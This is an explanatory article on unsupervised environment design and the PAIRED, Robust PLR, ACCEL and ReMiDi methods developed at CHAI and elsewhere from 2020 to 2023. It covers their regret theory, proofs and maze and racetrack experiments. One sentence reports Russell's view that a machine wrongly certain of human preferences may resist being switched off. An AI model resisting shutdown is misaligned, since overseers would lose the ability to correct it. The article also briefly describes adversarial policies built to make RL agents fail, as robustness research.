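# Unsupervised environment design and PAIRED at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and its collaborators, 2020–2023

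## The problem of brittle agents and why CHAI counted this work as safety research

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a way of training artificial agents in which an algorithm chooses the environments an agent practises in and changes them as the agent improves. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the method and introduced an algorithm for it called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). Most of the team worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and some belonged to its Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016 to study how people can keep control of increasingly capable AI systems. The team's experiments with simulated mazes and a simulated hopping robot were far from that concern, but they relate to it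 because many trained agents do well where they trained and fail in slightly different environments.

### Policies, levels and free parameters

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes.

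The main example in the PAIRED work is a maze on a square grid. The agent observes only a small patch of the grid around it, moves step by step, and earns a reward when it reaches the goal, a green square. A developer who builds this maze in simulation can leave the positions of the walls, the agent's starting square, and the goal as free parameters for an algorithm to set. Setting all of them produces a level, which is one particular maze.

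Dennis and colleagues write $\Theta$ for the set of values the free parameters can take. An environment with $\Theta$ still open is "underspecified", and picking a setting $\theta$ turns it into an ordinary environment with definite rules for how actions change the state of the world. The setting may also vary from one moment to the next, as when $\theta$ stands for a series of extra forces acting on a simulated robot. On a given level a policy $\pi$ earns

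$$U^{\theta}(\pi)=\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. UED is then the problem of finding a good function from policies to probability distributions over settings. Given this agent, with the skills it has today, which levels should it train on next? The developer still supplies the reward function. The algorithm may move the goal square about, but reaching it always counts as success.

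### Why trained agents break

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) starts from the brittleness of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. Agents trained this way often fail in environments only slightly different from those they trained in. Training reinforces whatever earns reward on the training levels, whether it is a general skill or a habit that happens to work there. If the goal were always in the top right corner, for example, an agent could earn full reward by heading up and to the right, and the developer would see no problem in the training scores. The failure would appear only when the goal moved. Many things change at once in deployment, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the real world varies in ways the simulator does not include.

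More varied training is the obvious remedy, but someone must choose the variations. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects may lie apart or on top of one another, and the developer may not know which arrangements are typical of the real warehouse. Listing all the awkward cases would take a long time and might be impossible. It is far easier to name what can vary, such as the position of each object. In UED, the developer names these free parameters and the algorithm chooses their values. The test of success is zero-shot transfer, which is how well the agent performs on unfamiliar levels without further training.

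Two older techniques already fitted this description. One, domain randomization, draws levels at random, regardless of what the agent can already do. It takes little computation and has worked in practice, notably in OpenAI's training of a robot hand to handle objects. In the maze, however, random placement produces scattered blocks and rarely a wall. Suppose each square has a one-half chance of holding a block. A straight corridor ten squares long, with walls on both sides, then requires thirty squares to come out right, and the odds of that at any given spot are one in $2^{30}$, or about one in a billion. An agent trained on such levels learns to step around a block but gets little practice in following a passage to a dead end and coming back. The levels also do not get harder once the agent has mastered them, and a good average score over random levels does not guarantee success on any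 particular hard one.

Minimax training goes to the other extreme. A second learner builds the levels, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Engineers in robust control have long prepared machines for the worst case in a similar way, and this makes sense when the opponent is suitably limited. But if the builder can place walls freely, the surest way to hold the agent's score at zero is to seal off the goal. Every policy then scores the same, so the training algorithm has no reason to prefer one action to another and the agent learns nothing. The developer could restrict the builder by hand, but would then need to know where difficult ends and impossible begins, and the choice of levels was automated to avoid needing that sort of knowledge.

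Dennis and colleagues observe that both techniques correspond to much older principles in decision theory. Domain randomization follows the principle of insufficient reason, which they trace to Laplace and which treats all possibilities as equally likely when nobody knows their probabilities. Minimax training follows Abraham Wald's maximin principle, which selects the option with the best worst case.

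### Regret

PAIRED instead scores levels by the agent's regret, which is the best score any policy could achieve on a level minus the score the agent gets. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, and consider an agent that can cross an open room but gets lost in corridors. In the open room, the best possible score is 1 and the agent scores 1, so its regret is 0. In a winding maze with a reachable goal, the best possible score is still 1 but the agent scores 0, so its regret is 1. If the goal is sealed behind walls, the agent scores 0, but so would a perfect navigator, so its regret is 0 again. A minimax builder values the winding maze and the sealed one equally because the agent fails in both. A builder rewarded with the agent's regret gains only from the winding maze, which the agent could learn to solve.

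The difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable score on a maze that an algorithm has just invented. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels as the first, the protagonist, and uses the difference between their scores as an estimate:

$$\text{REGRET}^{\theta}(\pi^P,\pi^A)=U^{\theta}(\pi^A)-U^{\theta}(\pi^P).$$

The level builder, which Dennis and colleagues call the adversary, receives this difference as its reward. An impossible maze gives it no reward because neither agent can solve it. Dennis and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the protagonist in the ideal case where all three learners reach an equilibrium.

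### Robustness at the edge of CHAI's programme

This work had little in common with CHAI's main research in 2020. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) blames the control problem on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers assume they have stated correctly. His example is the social media algorithm that maximizes engagement and, by his account, pushes its users towards extremes. CHAI proposed instead to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, are explicitly uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. The mathematical form of the proposal is the assistance game, played between a human and a machine that must work out what the human wants. Under suitable assumptions, such a machine lets people switch it off because it assumes that a human reaching for the switch knows best.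 Russell adds that a machine that has wrongly become certain of human preferences may still resist.

UED addresses agents that have the right objective but pursue it badly in unfamiliar environments. It does not address whether the objective is right. A maze agent has a fixed reward that is assumed to be correct during training, so under CHAI's classification it belongs to the standard model. If the objective is wrong, greater robustness doesn't help and could do harm, because the agent would then pursue the wrong objective competently in more environments.

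CHAI listed its work on robustness under the heading "Other research outputs". The main entry was "Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning", which Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and four colleagues published in 2020. An adversarial policy controls an opponent that is rewarded in training for making another agent fail. Gleave and his colleagues used such opponents to expose a serious failure in the best continuous-control policies of the day, which govern quantities such as the forces at a simulated robot's joints. The same policies had looked robust under other methods of testing. Russell took the result as clear evidence for a view common at CHAI, that AI systems which seem reliable may hide serious failures, and he expected it to turn researchers' attention towards worst-case performance. Three of the six authors, Dennis, Russell and Sergey Levine, also wrote PAIRED. Both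 projects used a learned opponent, the first to find hidden weaknesses in a finished agent and PAIRED to reduce weaknesses during training.

The publications listed in the September 2020 report do not include PAIRED. The next report, Russell (2022), *CHAI Progress Report*, lists both PAIRED and Robust PLR and records that NeurIPS selected PAIRED for an oral presentation. The listing is weak evidence that CHAI valued UED specifically for safety, because the same list covers a wide range of machine learning by CHAI's members and affiliates, including a method for combining several neural networks in one reinforcement learner. The 2022 report also repeats the 2020 description of CHAI's research programme almost word for word, with fragile reinforcement learning still under "other". The argument for UED as safety research appears in what the researchers wrote about their own papers.

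### The safety case in the authors' words

Dennis and colleagues set out their case for PAIRED in a broader impact statement, which NeurIPS required of every paper that year. Many of the risks of AI, they write, come from a system "acting unexpectedly in a situation the designer had not considered". UED could help address this by generating difficult environments automatically, "hopefully detecting troublesome cases before they appear in deployment settings". They also argue from decision theory that reasonable rules for choosing under uncertainty correspond to techniques for UED, so studying UED is another way to approach the general problem of building robust systems.

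Training on hard levels may produce a better agent, and searching for hard levels may also show a developer that an existing agent is unsafe to deploy. The experiments in the PAIRED paper address the first use by measuring how well agents cope with new mazes and altered physics. None of them tests whether the adversary can find the faults of a deployment-ready agent in time, so they don't show whether the second use works.

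Robust agents are more useful, and Dennis and colleagues name unemployment through automation and more capable automated weapons among the possible results. They add that the growing complexity of behaviour PAIRED produces could increase both the benefits and the harms, because more general robots would be used more widely. This makes it harder to count UED as safety research. A drone that copes with unexpected weather is less likely to crash into a bystander, but it is also a better weapon. Dennis and colleagues offer no way to get the safety benefit without the military one, but they argue that society will have none of the benefits of real-world AI unless somebody learns to make such systems robust.

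A year later Jiang and colleagues made a similar argument. They said that agents in the real world are liable to make many mistakes because of unexpected variation, so their method might prove "a useful tool in attaining safer, more reliable RL agents". They repeated the concessions on jobs and weapons and added a third, that society may come to rely too heavily on biased models. They also identified a weakness in the method. Somebody must choose the free parameters, and if that choice fits the intended use poorly, the agent will not be robust there.

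This narrows the earlier claim about situations the designer had not considered. An algorithm that can place walls will find arrangements no designer thought of, but it can't add water or change the lighting unless a designer made those free parameters. UED can therefore generate only new combinations of things that somebody has already listed. Jiang and colleagues reply, fairly, that every method of training for robustness has this problem, and that UED at least exposes it by making developers state where their simulator may differ from reality.

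CHAI explicitly connected UED to safety in May 2022, when it publicized ACCEL, a method that makes small edits to high-regret levels and keeps the edits that also have high regret. In its post *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, CHAI called the ability to promote transfer to unknown environments "an invaluable asset to safety". It also considered UED relevant to safety because designers can shape the finished policy by controlling the distribution of levels the policy trains on. This second reason is closer to CHAI's founding concern with human control than anything in the broader impact statements, but the post gives it only one sentence.

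On the TalkRL podcast episode *Michael Dennis on Human-Compatible AI, Game Theory, PAIRED, ARCTIC, EPIC*, Dennis described his interests in general terms as robustness in reinforcement learning, with the aim of making the interaction between AI systems and society more beneficial. He made the argument more fully in his doctoral thesis, *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (2023). Before a machine can solve a real problem, a designer has to write the problem down, for instance as a simulator, and the written version never quite matches the real one. Dennis calls the resulting loss specification error. It comes partly from leaving out helpful information and partly from including false information.

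The standard way to handle missing knowledge is to assign probabilities to whatever is uncertain. Dennis constructs a case where this is unworkable in practice because the designer would have to describe the task in excessive detail, while an instruction close to "do as well as you can in the worst case" works. Instructions of this kind, which include "keep your largest regret small", let a designer ask for robustness to some feature of the world without first modeling it. The thesis presents UED as a way to carry out such instructions with large-scale reinforcement learning, and a chapter on PAIRED follows.

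On this reading, UED is much less of an outlier at CHAI. Assistance games assume that designers cannot write down what they want and that any written version will be wrong. UED makes the same assumption about the environment in which the agent will act. The analogy is limited, because a machine in an assistance game can keep learning about its human while it works, whereas UED happens before deployment.

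### People and money

PAIRED was mainly a Berkeley paper. Dennis, then a doctoral student of Russell's, shared first authorship with Natasha Jaques of Google's Brain team, and the other authors were Eugene Vinitsky, Alexandre Bayen, Russell, Andrew Critch and Levine. Critch, a CHAI researcher, had co-written a long analysis of existential risk from AI that year. A gift from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research on threats to humanity's survival, funded the work, and Google Research paid for the computation.

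The next steps came largely from Britain and Facebook. Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel, who all held posts at both University College London and Facebook's AI laboratory, had developed Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) with no CHAI co-authors. PLR revisits useful past levels. Dennis then joined them, along with Jack Parker-Holder of Oxford and Jakob Foerster of Facebook, to connect PLR with the theory behind PAIRED. Together they developed Robust PLR, which trains only on the revisited levels. Jiang and Dennis shared first authorship, and Dennis was the only author from Berkeley. Jiang and colleagues state that Facebook funded the work, whereas an existential-risk charity had funded the PAIRED paper. The change of funder is unsurprising, since the technique's appeal does not depend on an interest in safety.

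The same six people wrote the ACCEL paper in 2022 with Mikayel Samvelyan. CHAI identified only Dennis as its own, though Russell names Foerster, by then at Oxford, among CHAI's new affiliates. Dennis later joined the Open-Endedness team at Google DeepMind. According to *Michael Dennis*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he was involved at DeepMind in Genie 1 and 2, models that generate playable environments, and now looks for ways to keep open-ended AI systems safe and controllable.

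## What the theory proves about minimax regret

PAIRED guarantees that, under ideal conditions, the protagonist ends up with a minimax regret policy, meaning one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. This guarantee is useful only if such policies are good and training actually reaches them.

### Three rules for decisions under ignorance

Dennis and colleagues start from the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that cannot see everything around it. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of observations $O$. A transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state, an observation function $\mathcal{I}$ determines what the agent perceives, and a reward function $\mathcal{R}$ and discount factor $\gamma$ score the result. In the maze, the state includes the whole grid, but the agent perceives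 only a five-by-five patch and the direction it is facing. An underspecified environment adds the parameter set $\Theta$:

$$\mathcal{M}=\langle A,O,\Theta,S,\mathcal{T},\mathcal{I},\mathcal{R},\gamma\rangle,\qquad \mathcal{T}:S\times A\times\Theta\to\Delta(S),$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states. The parameters act through the transition function. A step forward has a different result if $\theta$ puts a wall there.

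The student must choose a policy without knowing which level it will face or how likely each level is. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance. Domain randomization, minimax training and PAIRED each follow a different rule for making such a decision.

| Training method | Levels it supplies | Decision rule | Policy the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | All settings, equally often | Insufficient reason | Highest average return |
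| Minimax training | Settings where the student scores lowest | Maximin | Highest worst-case return |
| PAIRED | Settings where the student's regret is highest | Minimax regret | Lowest worst-case regret |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. In symbols, it selects

$$\pi_{\text{MMR}}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}U^{\theta}(\pi')-U^{\theta}(\pi)\Big].$$

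The correspondence extends beyond these three rules. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, choosing suitable training levels for each policy can reproduce almost any ranking of deterministic policies. The ranking must place one policy above another whenever the first policy's worst result beats the second's best, and it must rank policies equally if they are certain to get the same result. Nearly every serious decision rule meets these conditions, so the theorem shows that UED is general but gives no reason to prefer minimax regret. The paper supports that preference with two small examples.

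### When minimax regret picks the policy that succeeds

In both examples, a return of 75 or more counts as success and a return of 0 or less counts as failure. The smaller example has two policies and two levels.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Bold | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No policy can succeed on Level 2, which resembles a maze with a sealed goal. Maximin ranks policies only by their worst return, so it selects the cautious policy, which always fails but has a worst return one point higher. Minimax regret selects the bold policy because its return is never more than one point below that of the best alternative.

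The larger example has five levels and is a case against domain randomization. A safe policy scores 75 on every level. Each of its five rivals scores 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. A rival averages 80 on a random level, so the principle of insufficient reason selects a rival. Changing how often each level appears would not make the safe policy win, because the rivals' scores average 80 on every level, so at least one rival always averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the safe policy because its regret is 25 on every level, while each rival has a regret of 100 on the level it fails.

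Theorem 1 of the PAIRED paper generalizes these examples. Suppose every return is either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$. Suppose also that the gap $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$ is larger than the spread of returns within either class, and that there is a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, meaning every level where success is possible. Then a minimax regret policy also succeeds on every solvable level. The policy that succeeds on all of these levels has regret no larger than the spread within a class, which is smaller than the gap. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimize maximum regret.

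The argument assumes that a policy either succeeds or fails on a level, but a randomized policy can succeed on some runs and fail on others. Suppose the agent picks one of the five rivals at random before each run. On every level four of them score 100 and one scores 0, so the agent's expected return is 80 and its regret is 20, which is less than the safe policy's 25. This mix minimizes worst-case regret even though it fails on one run in five and the safe policy never fails. The best possible return on each level is 100 and no policy averages more than 80 across the five levels, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below 20.

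This calculation, which Dennis and colleagues do not make but which uses only their numbers, shows that Theorem 1 is true for deterministic policies but false once policies may randomize. A rare failure adds little to expected regret, and a higher score elsewhere can offset it. The proof still gives a weaker guarantee that, on any solvable level, the probability of failure is at most the larger spread divided by the gap, or one-third in this example. If every success is worth exactly 1 and every failure exactly 0, both spreads are zero and the original guarantee holds. The effect is also known in other fields. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds that when neither a treatment nor no treatment is clearly better, randomizing between them balances the worst-case regret of a wrong choice.

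Theorem 1's conditions are hard to meet even for deterministic policies. In the PAIRED mazes, an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the allowed steps it has used. A success therefore earns between 0.1 and nearly 1, and a failure earns 0. Returns for success vary by about 0.9, but the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1, so the theorem does not cover the paper's main test. A minimax regret policy might give up on a long maze where the best possible return is 0.3 if doing so kept it from losing more than 0.3 by being slow on another maze.

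### PAIRED's training loop and its equilibrium

PAIRED trains the adversary, protagonist and antagonist together by repeating four steps.

1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze, its first action places the agent, its second places the goal, and each of the next 50 places a wall. Placing a wall on an occupied square does nothing, so the adversary can build with fewer.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
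3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

$$\text{REGRET}\approx\max_{\tau^A}U^{\theta}(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U^{\theta}(\tau^P)\big],$$

where $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are single runs by the two students.

4. A reinforcement learning update adjusts each learner. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

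Neither student can affect the other's score, so each does best in this game by raising its own return. If quick solutions earn more, the antagonist scores higher on easier levels. The adversary therefore gets the largest difference between their scores from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the adversary must find a harder one. Dennis and colleagues expect this to produce a curriculum that gets harder as the protagonist improves.

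Their Theorem 2 shows that if this process ends in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. The theorem also assumes that the antagonist and the adversary are jointly optimal, meaning they could not gain by changing their strategies together. To prove it, Dennis and colleagues treat these two as one player who chooses both a level and a policy for it. The combined player gains what the protagonist loses, so the game is a two-player zero-sum game. On any level, the combined player does best by choosing the best possible policy, which makes the difference in scores equal to the protagonist's true regret. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, a player in equilibrium has the smallest worst-case loss available to it.

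The assumption of joint optimality is essential. Suppose both students stand still whatever they see, and the adversary seals off the goal. Neither student can gain by moving, because the goal is unreachable, and the adversary cannot gain by opening the maze, because both students would still score 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist has learned nothing and has large regret on every solvable maze. Only a joint change, in which the adversary opens the maze and the antagonist learns to cross it, would expose the failure. PAIRED gives the adversary and the antagonist the same reward but updates them separately, so it does not ensure that they find such changes.

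Without assuming joint optimality, Dennis and colleagues prove a weaker result, that at any equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the difference between them to zero, so at equilibrium the antagonist has no advantage, even on the level that suits the adversary best. The result is useful if the antagonist is highly capable. In the sealed maze, where neither agent moves, it guarantees only that the protagonist does as well as a motionless antagonist.

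Theorem 2 is also hard to combine with Theorem 1, because equilibria of zero-sum games often require the players to randomize, and Theorem 1 fails when they do. In the example with five levels, a protagonist in equilibrium must have the best average return on the adversary's mix of levels. The safe policy never has the best average, since some rival always averages at least 80. The only protagonist policy that satisfies Theorem 2 in this example is the even mix of rivals, which fails one time in five. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still describes the guarantee as an equilibrium student capable of solving all solvable levels, given suitable rewards. In this example, the equilibrium student can solve every level but does not do so reliably.

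### Why Robust PLR trains on less data

Unlike PAIRED, which has to learn to build useful levels, PLR only has to recognize them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) assumed no control over the level generator beyond the ability to recreate a level from an identifier such as a random seed. Before each episode, a weighted coin flip determines whether the student plays a new level or returns to an old one. After the episode, PLR scores the level by how far the student's results differed from its own predictions. A student predicts its results accurately on levels it has mastered and on levels far beyond it, so large errors tend to occur on levels at the edge of its ability.

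To choose an old level, PLR combines two probability distributions:

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)P_S+\rho P_C.$$

$P_S$ favours levels whose scores rank high. $P_C$ favours levels the student has not played for a long time, because their scores describe an earlier version of the student. The constant $\rho$ sets the balance between $P_S$ and $P_C$.

PLR worked well but had no guarantee of robustness. Jiang and colleagues gave PLR one by modelling it as a game with two teachers, called the dual curriculum game. One teacher provides a share $p$ of the training, using the levels where the student's regret is highest, and the other provides the rest, using levels drawn at random. For this model to apply, PLR must score levels by estimated regret instead of prediction error.

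At equilibrium the student does as well as possible on the mixture, but it may do worse than it could on the high-regret levels alone. Let all returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$. Replacing the mixture with the high-regret levels changes a policy's average return by at most $(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$. A comparison between the student's policy and a better one can include this error twice, once for each policy. If $R^*$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret, it follows that

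$$\max_{\theta}\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi)\le R^*+2(B^+-B^-)(1-p).$$

For returns between 0 and 1, $p=0.5$ allows an excess of 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. With $p=0.9$, the excess is at most 0.2.

Jiang and colleagues print the corollary with the inequality backwards. In their version, worst-case regret is at least $R^*$ minus the error term, which is true of every policy. The proof in their appendix supports the upper bound given here. They also use $p$ inconsistently. In the formula, $p$ is the share of regret-maximizing levels, but the discussion after it recommends setting $p$ to 0, which makes sense only if $p$ is the share of random levels.

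The appendix also gives an example in which training on random levels can increase the student's worst-case regret. There are two special levels and many ordinary ones, returns lie between 0 and 1, and half the training levels are random ($p=0.5$). Two specialist policies each score 1 on their own special level and 0 elsewhere. Two generalists each score just over 0.5 on one special level, 0 on the other, and just over 0.25 on the ordinary levels. An even mix of the specialists has the smallest possible worst-case regret, 0.5. But the random levels make the generalists score slightly higher on average, so at equilibrium the student can mix the generalists instead, with a worst-case regret of nearly 0.75.

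Robust PLR removes the error term by training only on revisited levels, so that $p=1$. The student still plays newly generated levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them. If half the episodes are replays, the student learns from half as much data, and in theory this makes it more robust. Jiang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to REPAIRED, which combines replay with PAIRED's adversary. Both of its teachers maximize regret, so their goals don't conflict and the equilibrium policy is again minimax regret.

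The proof assumes a teacher that can select any level in $\Theta$ and has access to the true regret. Robust PLR selects only from levels its random generator has produced, and it uses estimates of regret. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that replay depends completely on the generator's quality. For example, Robust PLR cannot replay a long corridor if the generator never produces one.

### No proof that training converges

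All these theorems apply at an equilibrium, and none shows that training reaches one. Dennis and colleagues note that multi-agent learning may not converge, and Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not guarantee convergence.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED is unlikely to converge. PAIRED's proof assumes that the student chooses from a finite list of deterministic policies. In that setting, mixing strategies gives the game a simple structure, with no local optima to trap either side. Real students and adversaries are neural networks that change gradually during training. The resulting game lacks this structure, so the minimax theorem does not apply to it. Monette (2025), in *On Unsupervised Environment Design*, points out a separate problem with PLR, whose heuristics, such as ranking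 levels by score, may prevent its choice of levels from settling.

Monette and colleagues obtained the first convergence guarantee in the field by simplifying the adversary. Their adversary assigns probabilities to a fixed, finite set of levels instead of building new ones, and it earns a bonus for spreading its choices. For any given student, the adversary then has a single best strategy that is easy to find. If the adversary also learns much faster than the student, training provably reaches a point where small adjustments bring neither side more than a negligible gain. The guarantee is local, so a very different policy might have much lower regret. In their experiments, they dropped several of the proof's assumptions because those assumptions hurt performance.

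### Levels below the worst case

Minimax regret gives its strongest guarantee when one policy can be the best on every level, because the smallest worst-case regret is then zero. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) extends this to imperfect training. If the agent fully observes its level, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, whatever the mix of levels from $\Theta$ at deployment. If the agent observes its level only partially, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

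Unavoidable regret can stop an agent from learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. A correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong turn earns −1. The agent can only guess, so its expected return is 0 and its regret is 1. In ordinary mazes the agent can earn at most 0.9, so its regret there is never above 0.9. A regret-maximizing adversary will therefore keep supplying T-mazes forever, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes and fails in all the others still counts as a minimax regret policy.

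Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation, and their solution is to apply minimax regret repeatedly. They first find an equilibrium of the original game and note which levels the adversary uses. Then they hold the agent's behaviour fixed for every sequence of observations and actions that can arise on those levels, remove the levels, and solve the game again for the rest. They repeat this until the adversary has used every level. They prove that the policy stays minimax regret throughout, that its regret on the removed levels does not change, and that no round raises its worst-case regret on the levels that remain. They call the result Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and their algorithm for finding it ReMiDi.

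One ReMiDi experiment shows that a policy can satisfy minimax regret and still fail at a task it could have solved. The agent must pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary decides whether to reveal which one it is. Rewards are ten times larger when the answer is hidden, so guessing leaves an unavoidable regret of about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can be at most 2. Robust PLR and ReMiDi both produced policies that satisfied minimax regret. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent guessed equally badly when the answer was hidden but was always right when it was visible.

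Beukman and colleagues designed their environments to have unavoidable regret, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. They expect it to matter more as environments become more complex and estimates of regret improve. Their guarantees also hold only at equilibrium, and ReMiDi must reach an equilibrium in every round. The method requires information about which sequences of observations and actions are possible on which levels. They could compute this exactly in their experiments, but that might not be possible in a larger environment.

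Another response is to stop scoring levels by regret. Monette and colleagues use learnability instead in some of their experiments. For tasks with only success or failure, learnability is the student's success rate multiplied by its failure rate, so it is low for levels that are far too easy or far too hard. But using it makes the game no longer zero-sum, so their convergence guarantee does not apply. Learnability would not remove the T-mazes either, because a student that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives each T-maze the highest possible score, one-quarter.

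## What the experiments found, from PAIRED to ACCEL

None of the theorems shows that training reaches an equilibrium, so evidence that these methods produce robust agents has to come from experiments. In the main studies, researchers train agents on levels from a simple generator, then test them without further training on mazes, racetracks or terrain that the generator would rarely or never produce.

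### PAIRED's first results

Dennis and colleagues trained their maze agents on a 15×15 grid with a solid border, which left 169 squares where the adversary could place up to 50 walls. They compared PAIRED with domain randomization, minimax training, and a version of minimax training that used small populations of agents and adversaries. Only PAIRED's adversary kept lengthening the route to the goal while leaving the goal reachable, and PAIRED's agents learned to solve longer mazes than the other agents did.

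To test transfer, the researchers trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at every test maze. Most agents coped with the easy tests, which changed the number of walls or divided the grid into four rooms. The hard tests included Labyrinth, a spiral, and Maze, a branching network of passages with dead ends. PAIRED agents solved 40% of the Labyrinth trials and 18% of the Maze trials. Minimax agents solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved neither maze in any trial. With only 50 trials per maze for each method, one good agent could have produced all nine of PAIRED's successes on Maze.

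A larger problem with the comparison is that the random mazes had 25 walls, half as many as PAIRED's adversary could place. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50 walls a year later, PAIRED did worse than random levels. At that density, random placement produces enough structure to teach navigation, and after about 500 million steps agents trained on random levels solved almost all the test mazes. The zeros in the 2020 paper therefore mainly reflect how sparse its random mazes were.

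PAIRED's results also depended on how the adversary built its levels. In the version that worked, the adversary chose a square for each object. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that moved through the grid square by square and chose whether to place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. With that adversary, the longest routes that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version that worked. The researchers suspect that a square-by-square adversary builds mostly impossible mazes before it is trained. Such mazes always earn it zero regret, so it gets no signal about how to improve. They advise choosing a building procedure that yields solvable levels even when its choices are random, which requires some of the design knowledge that UED was supposed to replace.

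The researchers ran a second experiment with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied extra forces to the robot's joints, and over 300 rounds of training the researchers raised its maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's own to equal strength. A minimax adversary at full strength drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable, and robots trained with it coped better than minimax-trained robots when the researchers changed mass and friction. The experiment shows that training with regret avoids the collapse seen in minimax training, but it doesn't show that PAIRED improves on randomization, because the researchers didn't train any robots with random forces.

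### Two ways to estimate regret with one student

Robust PLR has no antagonist, so it must estimate regret from the student alone. The student's training algorithm already learns a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return the student will earn from a given situation onwards. Jiang and colleagues used it to build two estimates of regret.

The first, positive value loss, measures how often and how far results exceed the predictions:

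$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big),\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the amount by which step $k$ turned out better than predicted, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The inner sum is large when the rest of the episode went better than predicted, and a negative sum counts as zero. A student that sometimes beats its own predictions probably has room to improve, but the score depends on the student's current behavior. If the student fails a level in the same way every time, its predictions become accurate and the score is low, however well another policy might do.

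The second estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, reduces this dependence by using the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the student has ever earned on the level:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big).$$

Suppose a student once solved a maze for a return of 0.8 but now expects to earn 0.1. The regret estimate is 0.7, which is reasonable. If the student has never solved the maze, $R_{\max}$ is 0, and with accurate predictions the estimate is also 0. A sealed maze gets the same estimate, even though its true regret is 0 and the true regret of a solvable maze the student has never solved could be close to 1.

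### Robust PLR in mazes and on racetracks

Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method for 250 million steps in mazes with up to 25 walls, then tested them on eight harder mazes. They also built a driving task in which the agent sees its car from above and controls steering, acceleration and braking. A teacher draws the training tracks by placing up to 12 points. The agent receives a reward of 1,000 for covering the whole track, minus 0.1 for each time step. The test tracks are copies of 20 Formula One circuits, whose shapes cannot be reproduced with 12 points.

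| Training method | Average over eight test mazes (maximum 1) | Average return on 20 Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| Minimax training | 0.0 | not tested |

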